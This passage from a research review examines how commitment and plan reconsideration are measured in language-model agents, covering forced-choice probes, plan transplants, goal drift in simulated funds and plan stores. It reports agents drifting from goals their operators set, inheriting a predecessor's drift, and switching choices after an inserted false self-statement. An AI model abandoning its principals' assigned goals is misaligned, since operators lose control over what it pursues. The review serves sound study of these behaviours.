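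Even without these problems, Sim would not measure persistence, because it compares runs with one another and not with their own earlier decisions. Take the invoice case with two equally good fixes, and suppose that in ten runs the coding agent chooses each fix five times and always keeps to its choice. If the cosine is 1 for two runs with the same fix and 0.8 for two runs with different fixes, then 20 of the 45 pairs score 1 and 25 score 0.8, so

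Sim = (20 × 1 + 25 × 0.8) / 45 ≈ 0.89.

Suppose that another agent weighs the two fixes again at every step but always happens to prefer the rewrite. Its ten runs could score 1, and it would then score higher than the agent that sticks to its decisions.

### Telling an agent to commit

Mehta and Datta also tried to produce commitment with a prompt. After step 3, they told the agent to "commit to a specific reasoning strategy", state it, and not change strategies or start over. For comparison, other runs got a filler prompt of the same length, which told the agent to carry on as normal and work at its own pace. A third set got no extra prompt. All three sets continued from the same earlier steps.

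| | No extra prompt | Filler | Commitment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of states at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Variation in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

Runs with the commitment prompt varied 28% less than runs with the filler prompt, but only 15% less than runs with no extra prompt, and the 15% difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of the gap between the two prompts arose because the filler runs varied more than runs with no extra prompt. That increase may be due to chance, but the filler was also not quite neutral, because it included an instruction to proceed in whatever way seemed best.

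The filler results also cast doubt on the similarity measure. The filler made the states much more alike, but the runs became, if anything, more variable. Adding the same words to every transcript probably makes the states more similar whatever the agent has decided.

The prompt did not improve accuracy, and the agent still consistently failed all four questions it had consistently failed without it. This is roughly what one would expect from an instruction never to change strategy. An agent that obeyed it perfectly would resemble Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent, because the prompt gives no condition for stopping before reaching an answer. Mehta and Datta advise against general use of the prompt because it can reinforce a mistaken interpretation.

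The measure may still be useful for deciding which questions to run more times. It could distinguish questions with stable behaviour from those with variable behaviour fairly well from the first few steps of three runs (a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For this purpose, it matters little whether the similarity comes from the agent's decisions or from the documents it read.

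### When a move stops changing

Action commitment, the measure used by Okcu and colleagues in their grid world, has the advantage of following a single decision over time. They cut the reasoning short at up to 80 points and forced a choice each time. If *â*ₖ is the preferred move at point *k*, the commitment point is

*k*\* = min { *k* : *â*ₖ′ = *â*ₖ for every *k*′ ≥ *k* }.

For example, if the forced choices are up, left, up, up, left, left, left, the commitment point is the fifth choice. In 1,276 decisions by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preferred move changed an average of 6.0 times before it settled.

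Every decision has a commitment point by this definition, even if the model changes its preference until the very end. Changes became rarer, from 13.3% of points in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth, which shows that the preferences did settle. But one can identify the commitment point only after the reasoning is over. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, it changed its preference again in 8.9% of cases.

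Some early commitment may also be a default that didn't change during reasoning. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move a probability of 0.66 when that move was to the right, but only 0.14 when it was up or down. Decisions to go right also settled earliest, at a median of 0.39, and decisions to go down settled latest, at 0.61.

Okcu and colleagues compared these points with the point at which the model committed to a move in writing. They define this commitment as the first concluding sentence that names the chosen move, with no later sentence mentioning a different one. They found such a sentence in 753 decisions, and the forced choice had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. The definition probably accounts for some of this lead, because a model that wrote "go left" and later mentioned "up" only to dismiss it would be counted as committing only after that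 mention.

### Transplanted reasoning

Okcu and colleagues tested what controls the choice by taking the prompt from one decision, A, and adding the beginning of the reasoning from another, B, which had ended in a different move. They made 396 such pairs, cutting B's reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. At every cut, the model favoured B's move, giving it an average probability between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for A's.

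In BDI terms, the experiment may have transplanted a belief rather than an intention, so it doesn't establish that the reasoning carries a decision with it, as a transplanted plan would. All the decisions used the same grid, so the prompts differed mainly in where the agent was standing and whether it had the key or had opened the door. Before the commitment point, about two-thirds of the sentences in the reasoning described the surroundings. The transplanted text could therefore have given the model a false belief about its position, and B's move might have been sensible from there.

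In a second experiment, Okcu and colleagues made a much smaller change. At 240 points in the reasoning, they added a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that it had checked the grid again and naming its second-favourite move as correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases overall.

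So a settled preference resists contrary text better than an unsettled one, but not very well. It is hard to say how well it should resist. The inserted sentence gave no reason beyond a false claim to have checked, but a person who found in her own notes that she had rechecked the map and should turn left might reasonably believe them.

Editing the model's internal states had far less effect. The researchers could predict fairly well how decisive the model was from its activity over the last 12 tokens. But pushing this activity in the direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push did. Replacing the whole state over those tokens with the state from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. A different edit might work better, but these results show that an internal signal can track how settled a decision is without giving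 researchers a way to change the decision.

The greater limitation for the question of BDI commitment is still that this agent saw no earlier states or actions. If it settled on "left" at one step, that reasoning was gone by the next, so turning back did not mean abandoning a plan. The coding agent would be in the same position if the harness erased its plan, its test results and the rest of the transcript after every command. Okcu and colleagues say they use "commitment" only to describe what they measured, not as evidence of intentionality.

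### A sudden jump

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also cut reasoning short, but on problems in mathematics, logic and science. After each sentence *i*, they recorded the probability *p*ᵢ that the model gave to the start of its favourite answer. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise:

*i*\* = the *i* that maximises *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

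Scalena and colleagues found that the largest rise in gpt-oss-20b's confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Okcu and colleagues later found a more gradual process in the same model. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since one line of arithmetic can produce the answer to a mathematics problem all at once. Scalena and colleagues also excluded problems that the model got right without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. This selection favours reasoning that contains a large jump.

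The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The researchers call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer, although it often contains phrases that sound like doubt or rechecking.

To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they altered the same share before the boundary, it kept its answer in 61%. The setup made it easier to keep the answer when the later numbers were altered, because the model could still read all the intact reasoning before the boundary, whereas in the other runs they had removed everything after it. When they altered half the numbers after the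 boundary, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the later reasoning had some effect on the answer.

Related papers use "commitment" in other senses. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a model shows "observed commitment" once its answer is correct and stays correct at every later point checked, so a model that settled on a wrong answer would not meet the definition. *Voice Agents* (2026) uses "commitment boundary" for the point at which a system stops treating its interpretation of speech as provisional and stores it, builds a plan on it or requests an action. This is closer to the BDI sense because later behaviour then depends on the stored interpretation, but the paper describes how to design such a system rather than how to test one.

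### Planning beyond what the agent has seen

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, apply "commitment" to whole plans. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who ran the think-of-a-number experiment.) They introduce planning commitment as the length of plan that an agent carries out before it looks again, but their formal definition depends on which facts the plan may rely on. A conservative agent relies only on what it has been told or has observed, while an aggressive agent guesses the remaining facts and plans all the way to the goal.

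These definitions can give different results. A ten-step route through rooms the agent has already seen is conservative, while a single step towards a room it only guesses exists counts as commitment. The coding agent would be conservative if it first checked whether the rounding function was at fault, and aggressive if it assumed it was and planned the whole repair.

The main test was a game in which the agent had to find a coin in a building with nine rooms. The agent knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms were connected. In some runs, the aggressive agent also received accurate statistics, such as that one room lay directly east of another in 86% of the buildings. The table gives averages over the three models tested, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, when the model wrote the plan itself:

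| Strategy | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

All the agents found the coin in nearly every building. Guessing without good information saved few calls and caused many failed moves, whereas guessing with the statistics saved over 40% of the calls. An agent that started out aggressive and became conservative after some failures fell between the aggressive and conservative agents. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend aggressive planning where the agent has reliable background knowledge and can easily undo a mistake, such as clicking the wrong link on a familiar website. They recommend conservative planning for work such as laboratory procedures, where a wrong action may have serious consequences.

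This trade-off is useful, but the persistence comes from the program around the model. The program carried out each plan until the plan ended or the environment rejected an action, without consulting the model in between. In a fifth of the aggressive agents' planning rounds, a move led to a different room from the one named in the plan. The program carried on regardless, and nearly all of these rounds ended in a rejected action. The arrangement resembles the bold agents in the Tileworld, which also finished their plans before replanning. It doesn't show whether the model would have kept to a plan it was free to change.

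The researchers also told the models which strategy to follow, so the results reflect those instructions rather than the models' natural tendencies. Failed attempts can also have causes other than the strategy. In a variant where the model wrote a formal description of the building and a separate solver found the route, DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.6 failed attempts per problem even when it was conservative, almost always because it had not updated its own location.

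That variant also produced a little evidence about reconsideration. When Gemini-3-Flash had the statistics, its plans more often contradicted connections it already knew about (0.79 times per problem, compared with 0.47 without the statistics). In some cases, it put a likely connection back into its description after finding that the connection was absent, so it failed to drop an assumption when it had good reason to. However, this may have happened because the prompt kept repeating the statistic, rather than because the model was attached to its earlier plan.

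### "Intention" before the first word

In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) defines the "intention state" as the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, just before the first token of the reply. The "collapse" is the model's choice of particular words, which loses some of the information in that state. He proposes three measures.

The first, intention entropy, is the spread of the model's probabilities for its first token:

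*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary.

If one token is certain, *H* is 0 bits, and if two are equally likely, it is 1 bit. This entropy has little to do with whether the model has decided what to do. Suppose the coding agent is certain to rewrite the rounding function but is equally likely to start its reply with "I'll" or "Let's". Its entropy at the first token would be 1 bit. If it had not decided which fix to use but always started with "The", its entropy there would be 0 bits.

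In one of Vera's experiments, Mistral-7B answered 200 school mathematics problems. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of only the answer, the model's entropy fell from 1.42 to 0.37 bits and its accuracy rose from 5.5% to 53%. But the answer-only prompt ended with "Answer:" and the other with "Solution:", and these words lead to different openings. Within each condition, entropy was almost unrelated to whether the model got a given problem right. In a larger study of three models and three sets of problems, asking for reasoning lowered the entropy in Mistral but raised it in Llama-3.1-8B. Vera warns that the measure is sensitive to how the prompt ends and does not measure uncertainty about the decision.

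The second measure, effective dimensionality, describes how internal states vary across a whole set of problems:

*d* = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where each λⱼ is the amount of variation along one direction. If three directions have equal variation and the rest have none, *d* is 3²/3 = 3. Since it describes a set of problems, it cannot show whether the model has settled on anything in a particular case. The ranking can also depend on the method. In the Mistral experiment, prompts that asked for reasoning scored higher than direct prompts when Vera combined several layers (2.85 against 2.43), but lower when he took the layers one at a time.

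The third measure, recoverability, is how well a simple classifier can predict from the model's internal state whether the answer will be right. For Mistral with step-by-step reasoning, the classifier scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. It may have learned to recognise easy problems, in which case the score would not be evidence of what the model was going to do. Vera does not claim that language models have conscious intentions. His measures do not require intentions in Bratman's functional sense either, since none of them tests whether the state guides anything later.

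### What the measures have in common

The table sets these measures against the roles of commitment in the earlier checklist:

| Measure | Unit | Time span | BDI role tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational commitment (Mehta and Datta) | Average cosine between runs | One step, compared across runs | None; it does not follow any run's own decision |
| Action commitment (Okcu and colleagues) | Position in the reasoning, from 0 to 1 | One decision, with a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning | Persistence of a preference within the decision, but not between steps |
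| Commitment boundary (Scalena and colleagues) | Sentence with the largest rise in confidence | One answer | None directly; later stability bears on persistence within the answer |
| Planning commitment (Huang and colleagues) | Which unobserved facts a plan may use; outcomes in failed attempts and calls | From writing a plan until it ends or an action fails | Release after a rejected action, but the surrounding program enforces persistence |
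| Intention entropy (Vera) | Bits | Before the first token | None |
| Effective dimensionality (Vera) | Effective number of directions | Before the first token, across many problems | None |
| Recoverability (Vera) | Classifier score, where 0.5 is chance | Before the first token | None |

Most of these measures stop before the agent has a chance to keep or drop a plan. The planning experiment lasts long enough, but the model doesn't get to choose whether to keep its plan.

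### Designing a better test

*Proactive AI* (2026) proposes a way for chatbots to schedule and revise future messages. It takes from Bratman and from Cohen and Levesque the idea that an agent that intends to act later must persist with its plan but be able to revise it. A test of commitment should therefore include situations where the agent ought to keep its plan and others where it ought to drop it.

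The invoice case with two equally good fixes could provide both. The experimenter lets the agent choose a fix and write its own plan. She keeps the full transcript and then has the agent make several unrelated tool calls, so the plan has to last across steps. Finally, she compares each run's actions with that run's own plan rather than with other runs.

She also needs to match the evidence the agent sees with and without a plan. An agent that plans to rewrite the rounding function will probably open the file that contains it, and reading the file might be enough to make the rewrite likely. For each run with a plan, she could therefore add a second run in which she tells the agent to leave the choice until later, and give both runs exactly the same tool results. Mehta and Datta propose a similar experiment, in which the retrieved documents stay fixed while the reasoning varies.

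Next, she changes the situation so that a colleague moves the rounding function to another file after the agent has written its plan. An agent that merely repeats the planned command will look in the old file and fail. One that is pursuing the rewrite should find the function and continue.

In other runs, she introduces a tempting alternative. For example, the agent might find an existing helper function that would save a few lines of code if the agent rounded at the end. The benefit should be large enough to sway the twins that have no plan, because otherwise the agent's ignoring it is no evidence of commitment, but too small to justify reconsidering the plan.

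Finally, she fixes a release condition in advance. At the start, the developer tells every agent to leave the rounding function alone if the tax reports use it. Some agents later find that the tax reports do use it, and others find that the shipping labels do. Only the first group should drop the rewrite. She sets the condition beforehand because it is easy to find an excuse for an agent afterwards, as Cohen and Levesque's escape condition *q* showed. An agent might pass this part just by obeying the developer, so it also has to pass the other parts.

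The results could go into two scores, using only runs that planned the rewrite and their twins:

Hold = P(rewrites | temptation, plan) − P(rewrites | temptation, no plan)

Release = P(drops the rewrite | tax reports) − P(drops the rewrite | shipping labels)

Invented figures for three agents show why both are necessary:

| Agent | Rewrites when tempted, with and without a plan | Hold | Drops the rewrite for tax reports and for shipping labels | Release |
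|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 85% and 30% | 55 points | 95% and 10% | 85 points |
| Blindly committed | 100% and 30% | 70 points | 0% and 0% | 0 points |
| Ignores its plan | 30% and 30% | 0 points | 95% and 50% | 45 points |

The blindly committed agent scores highest on Hold, and would also do best on a simple measure of how often agents carry out their plans. The agent that ignores its plan scores fairly well on Release because it obeys the developer about the tax reports, even though it had no commitment to release.

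The experimenter could also use forced choices, as Okcu and colleagues did, to see whether the agent's preference held steady between the plan and the rewrite. After each tool call, she would interrupt a copy of the run and ask which fix it would use now. She would have to use copies because the question itself might prompt the agent to reconsider.

Such a test takes many runs. With 50 runs in each condition and rates near 50%, the standard error of a difference is about 10 percentage points, so a Hold score below 20 could easily be due to chance. Fifty runs on one bug would also show only how the agent handles that bug, so the runs would be better spread over many bugs with the same structure.

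## Do language-model agents reconsider their plans or only recompute them?

An agent can drop a plan at the right moment without having reconsidered it. Suppose the coding agent plans to rewrite the rounding function, finds that the tax reports use it, and decides to round at the end of the calculation instead. It may have treated the rewrite as settled until this discovery gave it a reason to think again. Or it may have worked out its next step from the whole transcript, as it does at every step, and got a different answer because the transcript now included the discovery.

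Reconsideration means reopening a settled question for a reason. An agent that only recomputes has settled nothing, so it produces each step afresh. It will often arrive at the same plan, but it may switch to a different one for no reason. If it has just a 5% chance at each step of switching between two equally good fixes, its chance of getting through 20 steps without switching is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

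### What would tell them apart?

An experimenter could copy a run just after the agent has written its plan and give each copy a different tool result: an empty result, an unrelated warning about date formats, or proof that the rounding function is sound. Suppose an agent that reconsiders changes its plan in 2%, 3% and 90% of such runs, respectively, while one that recomputes does so in 15%, 25% and 90%. Both respond equally well to the proof, so the experimenter can distinguish them only by how often they change plans after the empty result or the warning, neither of which is a good reason to do so.

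How much a reasoning model writes before each step is another clue to whether it reconsiders its plan. In the BDI control loop, the agent weighs its options again only when the function `reconsider` returns yes. A model that worked similarly would write little before a routine step and much more after a failed test. The extra text could reveal a reconsideration that ended with the agent keeping its plan, which its actions would not show. It is only a clue because a model may also write more when the next step is hard.

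An agent that drops part of a plan should revise whatever depended on it and leave the rest alone. If the coding agent switches to rounding at the end but leaves a half-finished rewrite in place, the invoices may be rounded twice.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's preferred action can change within a single decision for no apparent reason. While gpt-oss-20b was reasoning about its next move in the grid world, Okcu and colleagues also asked it six questions about its current state. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of these cases did any of its answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This looks like recomputation, but the model may have had reasons that the questions missed, such as noticing that a route was longer than it had thought. It was also still deciding, so it had no settled plan to reconsider.

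An agent can also give up too late or too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examines coding agents whose repairs run into faults in their environment, and defines two errors relative to the point when an agent has enough evidence about the fault. In over-persistence, the agent keeps making useless calls after that point. In premature handoff, it gives up before that point, or when it could still have made the repair.

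### Does Bratman's argument still apply?

Bratman argued that agents need plans partly because they can't think everything through at every moment. But a language-model agent calls its model at every step anyway. If the model writes no reasoning, an action that follows the plan saves almost no computation compared with an action of the same length that departs from it.

Models that reason before they act can save many tokens by not reconsidering their plans at every step. Suppose a routine step takes 200 tokens and weighing the two fixes takes another 1,500. Over 20 steps, an agent that weighs them every time writes 34,000 tokens, while one that weighs them only once, after the failed test, writes 5,500. The saving depends on the agent being able to tell, using few tokens, that its plan still stands.

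When a task changes, extra thinking raises an agent's token count. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted web agents with an additional requirement. Claude Haiku 4.5 took about 15 actions per task with or without the interruption, but its average output rose from 3,896 tokens to 5,595. Claude Opus 4.5's rose only from 1,635 to 1,773. Most of Haiku's increase came from tasks that it failed either way, so the extra thinking often didn't lead to success.

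Bratman also pointed out that people often have to act when it is hard to think carefully. A model late in a long session may be in a similar position, since its accuracy can fall as the context window fills. A decision it made early may be better than the one it would make at that point.

His point about coordination applies to language-model agents with little change. A colleague waiting for the rewrite is relying on the agent, however little computation it needs to think again. The agent's own later steps also rely on its earlier ones, and switching plans can waste finished work. For many such agents, these are probably stronger reasons to keep a plan stable than the computation saved by not rethinking it.

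### Do the Tileworld results carry over?

The Tileworld experiments measured when it pays to stick to a plan, but they depended on four things that experimenters with language models often lack:

| In the Tileworld | With a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| The agent had an explicit plan | Partly true: a written plan is easy to find, but the agent may depart from it without writing a new one |
| Deliberation had a known cost | Partly true: one can count tokens, but in many tests the world waits while the model thinks |
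| Experimenters set the rate of change | Sometimes true: they can schedule interruptions, but seldom vary how often the world changes by itself |
| A setting controlled boldness | Usually false: a prompt can ask for persistence, but may change other behaviour too |

The most serious problem is the lack of a setting for how often an agent reconsiders its plan. Fan and Lan, whose review covers eight families of agent software and 42 more specialised systems up to July 2026, list persistent intention with reconsideration and control over the agent's method among the combinations still missing. An experimenter could add such a setting to the harness, for example by letting the model revise its plan only every fifth step, but would then be measuring the harness's boldness, as in the planning experiments of Huang, Cao and colleagues.

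Pollack's committed agents did better in the Tileworld partly because less committed ones lost time thinking while holes disappeared. That advantage goes away if the world waits for the model and the score ignores tokens. On the other hand, the Tileworld agent worked alone, so its score left out any benefit that a stable plan brings to others. The Tileworld results therefore don't show whether a language-model agent should be bold, or how bold it should be. But the best policy still depends on how fast the world changes and how much time or compute thinking takes.

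The same caution applies to simple testbeds built for language models. They can show that a failure happens and help explain it, but how often it happens may depend on the testbed.

### When the user changes the task

Zou and colleagues built their test from 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or editing an online shop. They gave six models an incomplete or mistaken request, then sent a second message that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. They sent it after the agent had taken 60% of the number of actions it took when it received no second message.

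When the message added a requirement, Opus 4.5 met the final request in about 50% of tasks within ten actions of receiving it and in 55% within thirty. Mistral Large 3, the weakest model, reached about 23%. When the message corrected an error, Opus succeeded in more than 50% of tasks. Without the correction, most models almost never succeeded.

These gains show that the models used the message, but not that they reconsidered a plan. The message contained information the agent needed, so any agent that read it should have done better. It was also the user's latest instruction, so a model that only obeyed the latest instruction would have improved too, as would an open-minded BDI agent whose goals had changed.

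The failures are just as hard to interpret. The main comparison is with runs that never got the message, rather than runs that had the full request from the start, so it doesn't show how much harm the interruption did. Some tasks may have been too hard anyway. But there is little sign that agents threw away their earlier work. In tasks that a model completed both with and without the added requirement, it averaged between 0.6 and 3.9 fewer actions when the requirement was added.

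One of the examples does look like a failure to reconsider. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start from Randyland. In the unsuccessful run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. Besides following the new instruction, it had to work out which of its earlier steps that instruction had undone.

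### What should survive a change of aim?

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies agents that must keep, repair or discard each of their existing results when a user's aim changes. In one test environment, a set of travel-planning tasks, the results that typically remained valid accounted for 43% of the work of starting again.

He gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels and filtered them by location, then by rating. If the user asks it to check reviews as well, all three results are still valid. If the user would rather stay near the airport, the location results are out of date, and so are the rating results, because the agent filtered them from the old list.

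Chowdhury proves that deciding whether to keep each result by checking only its own requirement can't always work. Suppose an agent has filtered options by rating, and the user then changes some other requirement. Keeping the filtered result is a mistake if the user changed the location, but discarding it is a waste if the change was unrelated. The rating requirement is the same in both cases, so a fixed rule that checks only that requirement must be wrong in one of them.

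He compared three ways of using a model. It could judge each result separately, judge it with information about the results it was based on, or classify the user's change once and leave a program to work out the consequences. He scored the savings as

savings = (*c*<sub>restart</sub> − *c*<sub>method</sub>) / (*c*<sub>restart</sub> − *c*<sub>best</sub>),

where *c* is cost and "best" is the cheapest correct plan. If starting again costs 120 and the best plan costs 70, a method that costs 95 scores 0.5. The next table shows the scores on 188 artificial problems, with the number of outdated results the model wrongly reused in brackets:

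| How the model judged | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 0.28 (30) | 0.00 (0) | 0.04 (1) |
| With information about earlier results | 0.52 (2) | 0.60 (17) | 0.15 (0) |
| One classification | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) |

When GPT-4o mini judged each result separately, it reused nothing outdated but also saved nothing. These models revised too much in some cases and too little in others, and having the relevant information didn't fully solve the problem. But the results vary with the task. On another set of 150 revisions, GPT-4o scored 0.985 judging each result separately.

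The perfect scores reflect the whole system rather than the model. The program had an accurate record of dependencies and an exact solver completed the plan, so the model only had to recognise what kind of change the user had made. When Chowdhury paraphrased the requests for the travel tasks and hid some of the cues, this method's score fell to 0.90.

He also ran GPT-5 on 120 tasks with real tool calls. It passed 11% when it continued from its earlier work with the full transcript, 11% when it started again, and 52% when it kept the work but saw only a summary of what it had done and what remained. These results don't clearly show that the transcript tied the agent to its old plan. Starting again did no better, and much of the improvement with the summary may have come from the agent not having to work out what remained to be done.

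### Does drift mean weak commitment?

In the tests described so far, the user changed the task. Researchers studying goal drift test whether agents stick to an assigned goal when nobody has told them to change it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The agent's system prompt set a goal of either maximising profits or minimising emissions. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without instructing it to switch.

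Drift was the amount by which pressure lowered the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, drift was 0.2. With profit as the goal and a simple prompt, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. It fell sharply when the prompt described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore emissions.

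Some of the drift under the simple prompt may have been sensible. A fund manager who learns that the fund's companies are polluting groundwater has a reason to reconsider, unless the instructions rule that reason out. In BDI terms, the experimenters had not fully specified the escape condition.

In a second experiment, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then return to the emissions goal. A high drift score in this experiment means that the agent stayed with the temporary goal too long, so "drift" covers both too much revision and too little. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought low-emission stocks but often failed to sell the ones it had bought under the old plan.

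Arike and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. If the goal lost influence because it was far back in the context, filling the gap with a repeated token should have produced similar drift, but it mostly produced much less. They also replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text to see whether it would continue the pattern. Drift rose with the number of such replies. However, an agent that answers with nonsense gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal, and most correlations with drift in the main experiment were not significant. They call this result suggestive.

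Newer models do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the fund simulation with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, using an explicit prompt. They measured drift from the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*,

where *A* is the money in stocks that fit the goal, *M* the money in stocks that fit the rival goal, and *T* the total budget. A score of 0 means that all the money fits the goal, and 1 means that none does. Over 30 rounds of pressure to abandon the profit goal, all the newer models stayed at or close to zero.

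The experimenters then had the models take over after the older GPT-4o mini had drifted from the assigned goal over 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

Weak commitment doesn't easily explain this, because the same models had resisted the same kind of pressure when they started from a clean transcript. A simpler explanation is that the models were continuing the pattern. A more charitable one is that they took 30 rounds of unchallenged decisions as evidence of how the fund wanted them to read their instructions.

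Another experiment separates pattern continuation from deference to the latest instruction. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the experimenters rewrote the original system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The transcript contained no sign that the goal had changed, and it looked as though the models had been disobeying the prompt all along. The first two models' persistence therefore doesn't show blind commitment, since they had no change of instruction to respond to.

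Deference doesn't explain the differences between models well either. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than the Gemini models did, yet it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time.

Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover in a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to go by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The task was simpler, the transcripts differed in length, and the models may have viewed the goals differently, so the cause isn't clear.

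### Throwing good money after bad

Psychologists use "escalation of commitment" to mean putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Commitment in the BDI sense is different because it allows an agent to drop a plan once it has good evidence that the plan won't work.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. Either the model or a predecessor invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions. The model then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. People tend to give more to a failing division if they chose it themselves. When the chosen division had done badly, o4-mini gave it $4.65 million on average if the model had made the first choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. When the division had done well, o4-mini gave it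 over $14 million in both cases.

The model seems to have followed the performance figures, which is a good response to evidence. But we can learn little about reconsideration from this, because the first investment did not commit the model to a second one, and an agent that treated each allocation as a new problem would have done the same.

Two further experiments produced much more escalation. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they favoured the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one advised the other. These figures need checking, because the paper gives the average share of money for one division as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73.

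In the other experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, owned stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. The model gave that division 69% of the money on average. The experiment had no comparison version without these pressures, and the model had made no earlier decision of its own. The model may just have predicted what such a character would do, and the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to fund the division.

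Other tests have found no such bias. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120b under any of twelve conditions, with 160 trials in each. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapts a more demanding measure, which estimates how good an alternative must be for the agent to be equally likely to keep or abandon its goal, and compares this with the best point to switch. Most of the models tested differed from people on this task.

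Agents that search for information are a closer parallel to the invoice case. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked agents questions about invented people and organisations, such as which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. In some runs, the agent's transcript already contained ten steps along a false trail, for example through the event's organising committee. For comparison, other runs contained ten equally long steps through irrelevant documents. An agent counted as switching if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

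Eight of the nine models switched less often after the false trail than after the irrelevant steps. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs after the irrelevant steps but only 23.5% after the false trail. For seven others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and they still switched in over 80% of runs. MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference.

The length and recency of the earlier steps can't explain this, since they were the same in both conditions. But the false trail supplied names to search for next, and the prompt told the agent to continue "from where you left off". An agent could have stayed on the trail because it was following a pattern or an instruction.

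If the agents were sticking to a decision of their own, they should have switched less often when the work was presented as their own. Xiao and Yu gave them a summary of the same steps, described either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant, and detected no difference in any model. Qwen3-Next's estimated rate of switching was 8 points lower when the work was attributed to the previous assistant, which is the opposite of the expected effect.

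But both versions contained only a record of searches, with no decision to follow the false trail. A better test of commitment would add the sentence "I'll trace the organising committee first" to the agent's own message in some runs and to the previous assistant's notes in others.

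## Does adding an explicit plan store give a language-model agent commitments?

It is easy to insert a sentence such as "I'll trace the organising committee first" into a transcript, but a model can ignore it at the next step. Developers can instead keep the plan in a plan store, outside the process that proposes actions, as BDI programs have always done. Adding a plan store does not give a language-model agent commitments, however, if the model can rewrite the plan at any time.

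### Who can change the plan?

Three designs differ in where they keep the plan and what can change it:

| Design | Where the plan is | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| To-do list | In a list that the model edits through a tool | The model, at any step and for any reason |
| Planner and executor | In a program that carries out the steps | The planner, when the program hands control back to it |
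| BDI interpreter that calls a model | In the interpreter's record of intentions | The interpreter's rules, though a model may write the plans or supply the facts the rules depend on |

In the invoice case, a to-do list would have one entry for each of the three steps. The list is easier to find than a paragraph of prose, and the harness can reinsert it after compaction, so the agent is less likely to lose its plan. But the model can still replace "rewrite the rounding function" with "fix the currency code" at any time.

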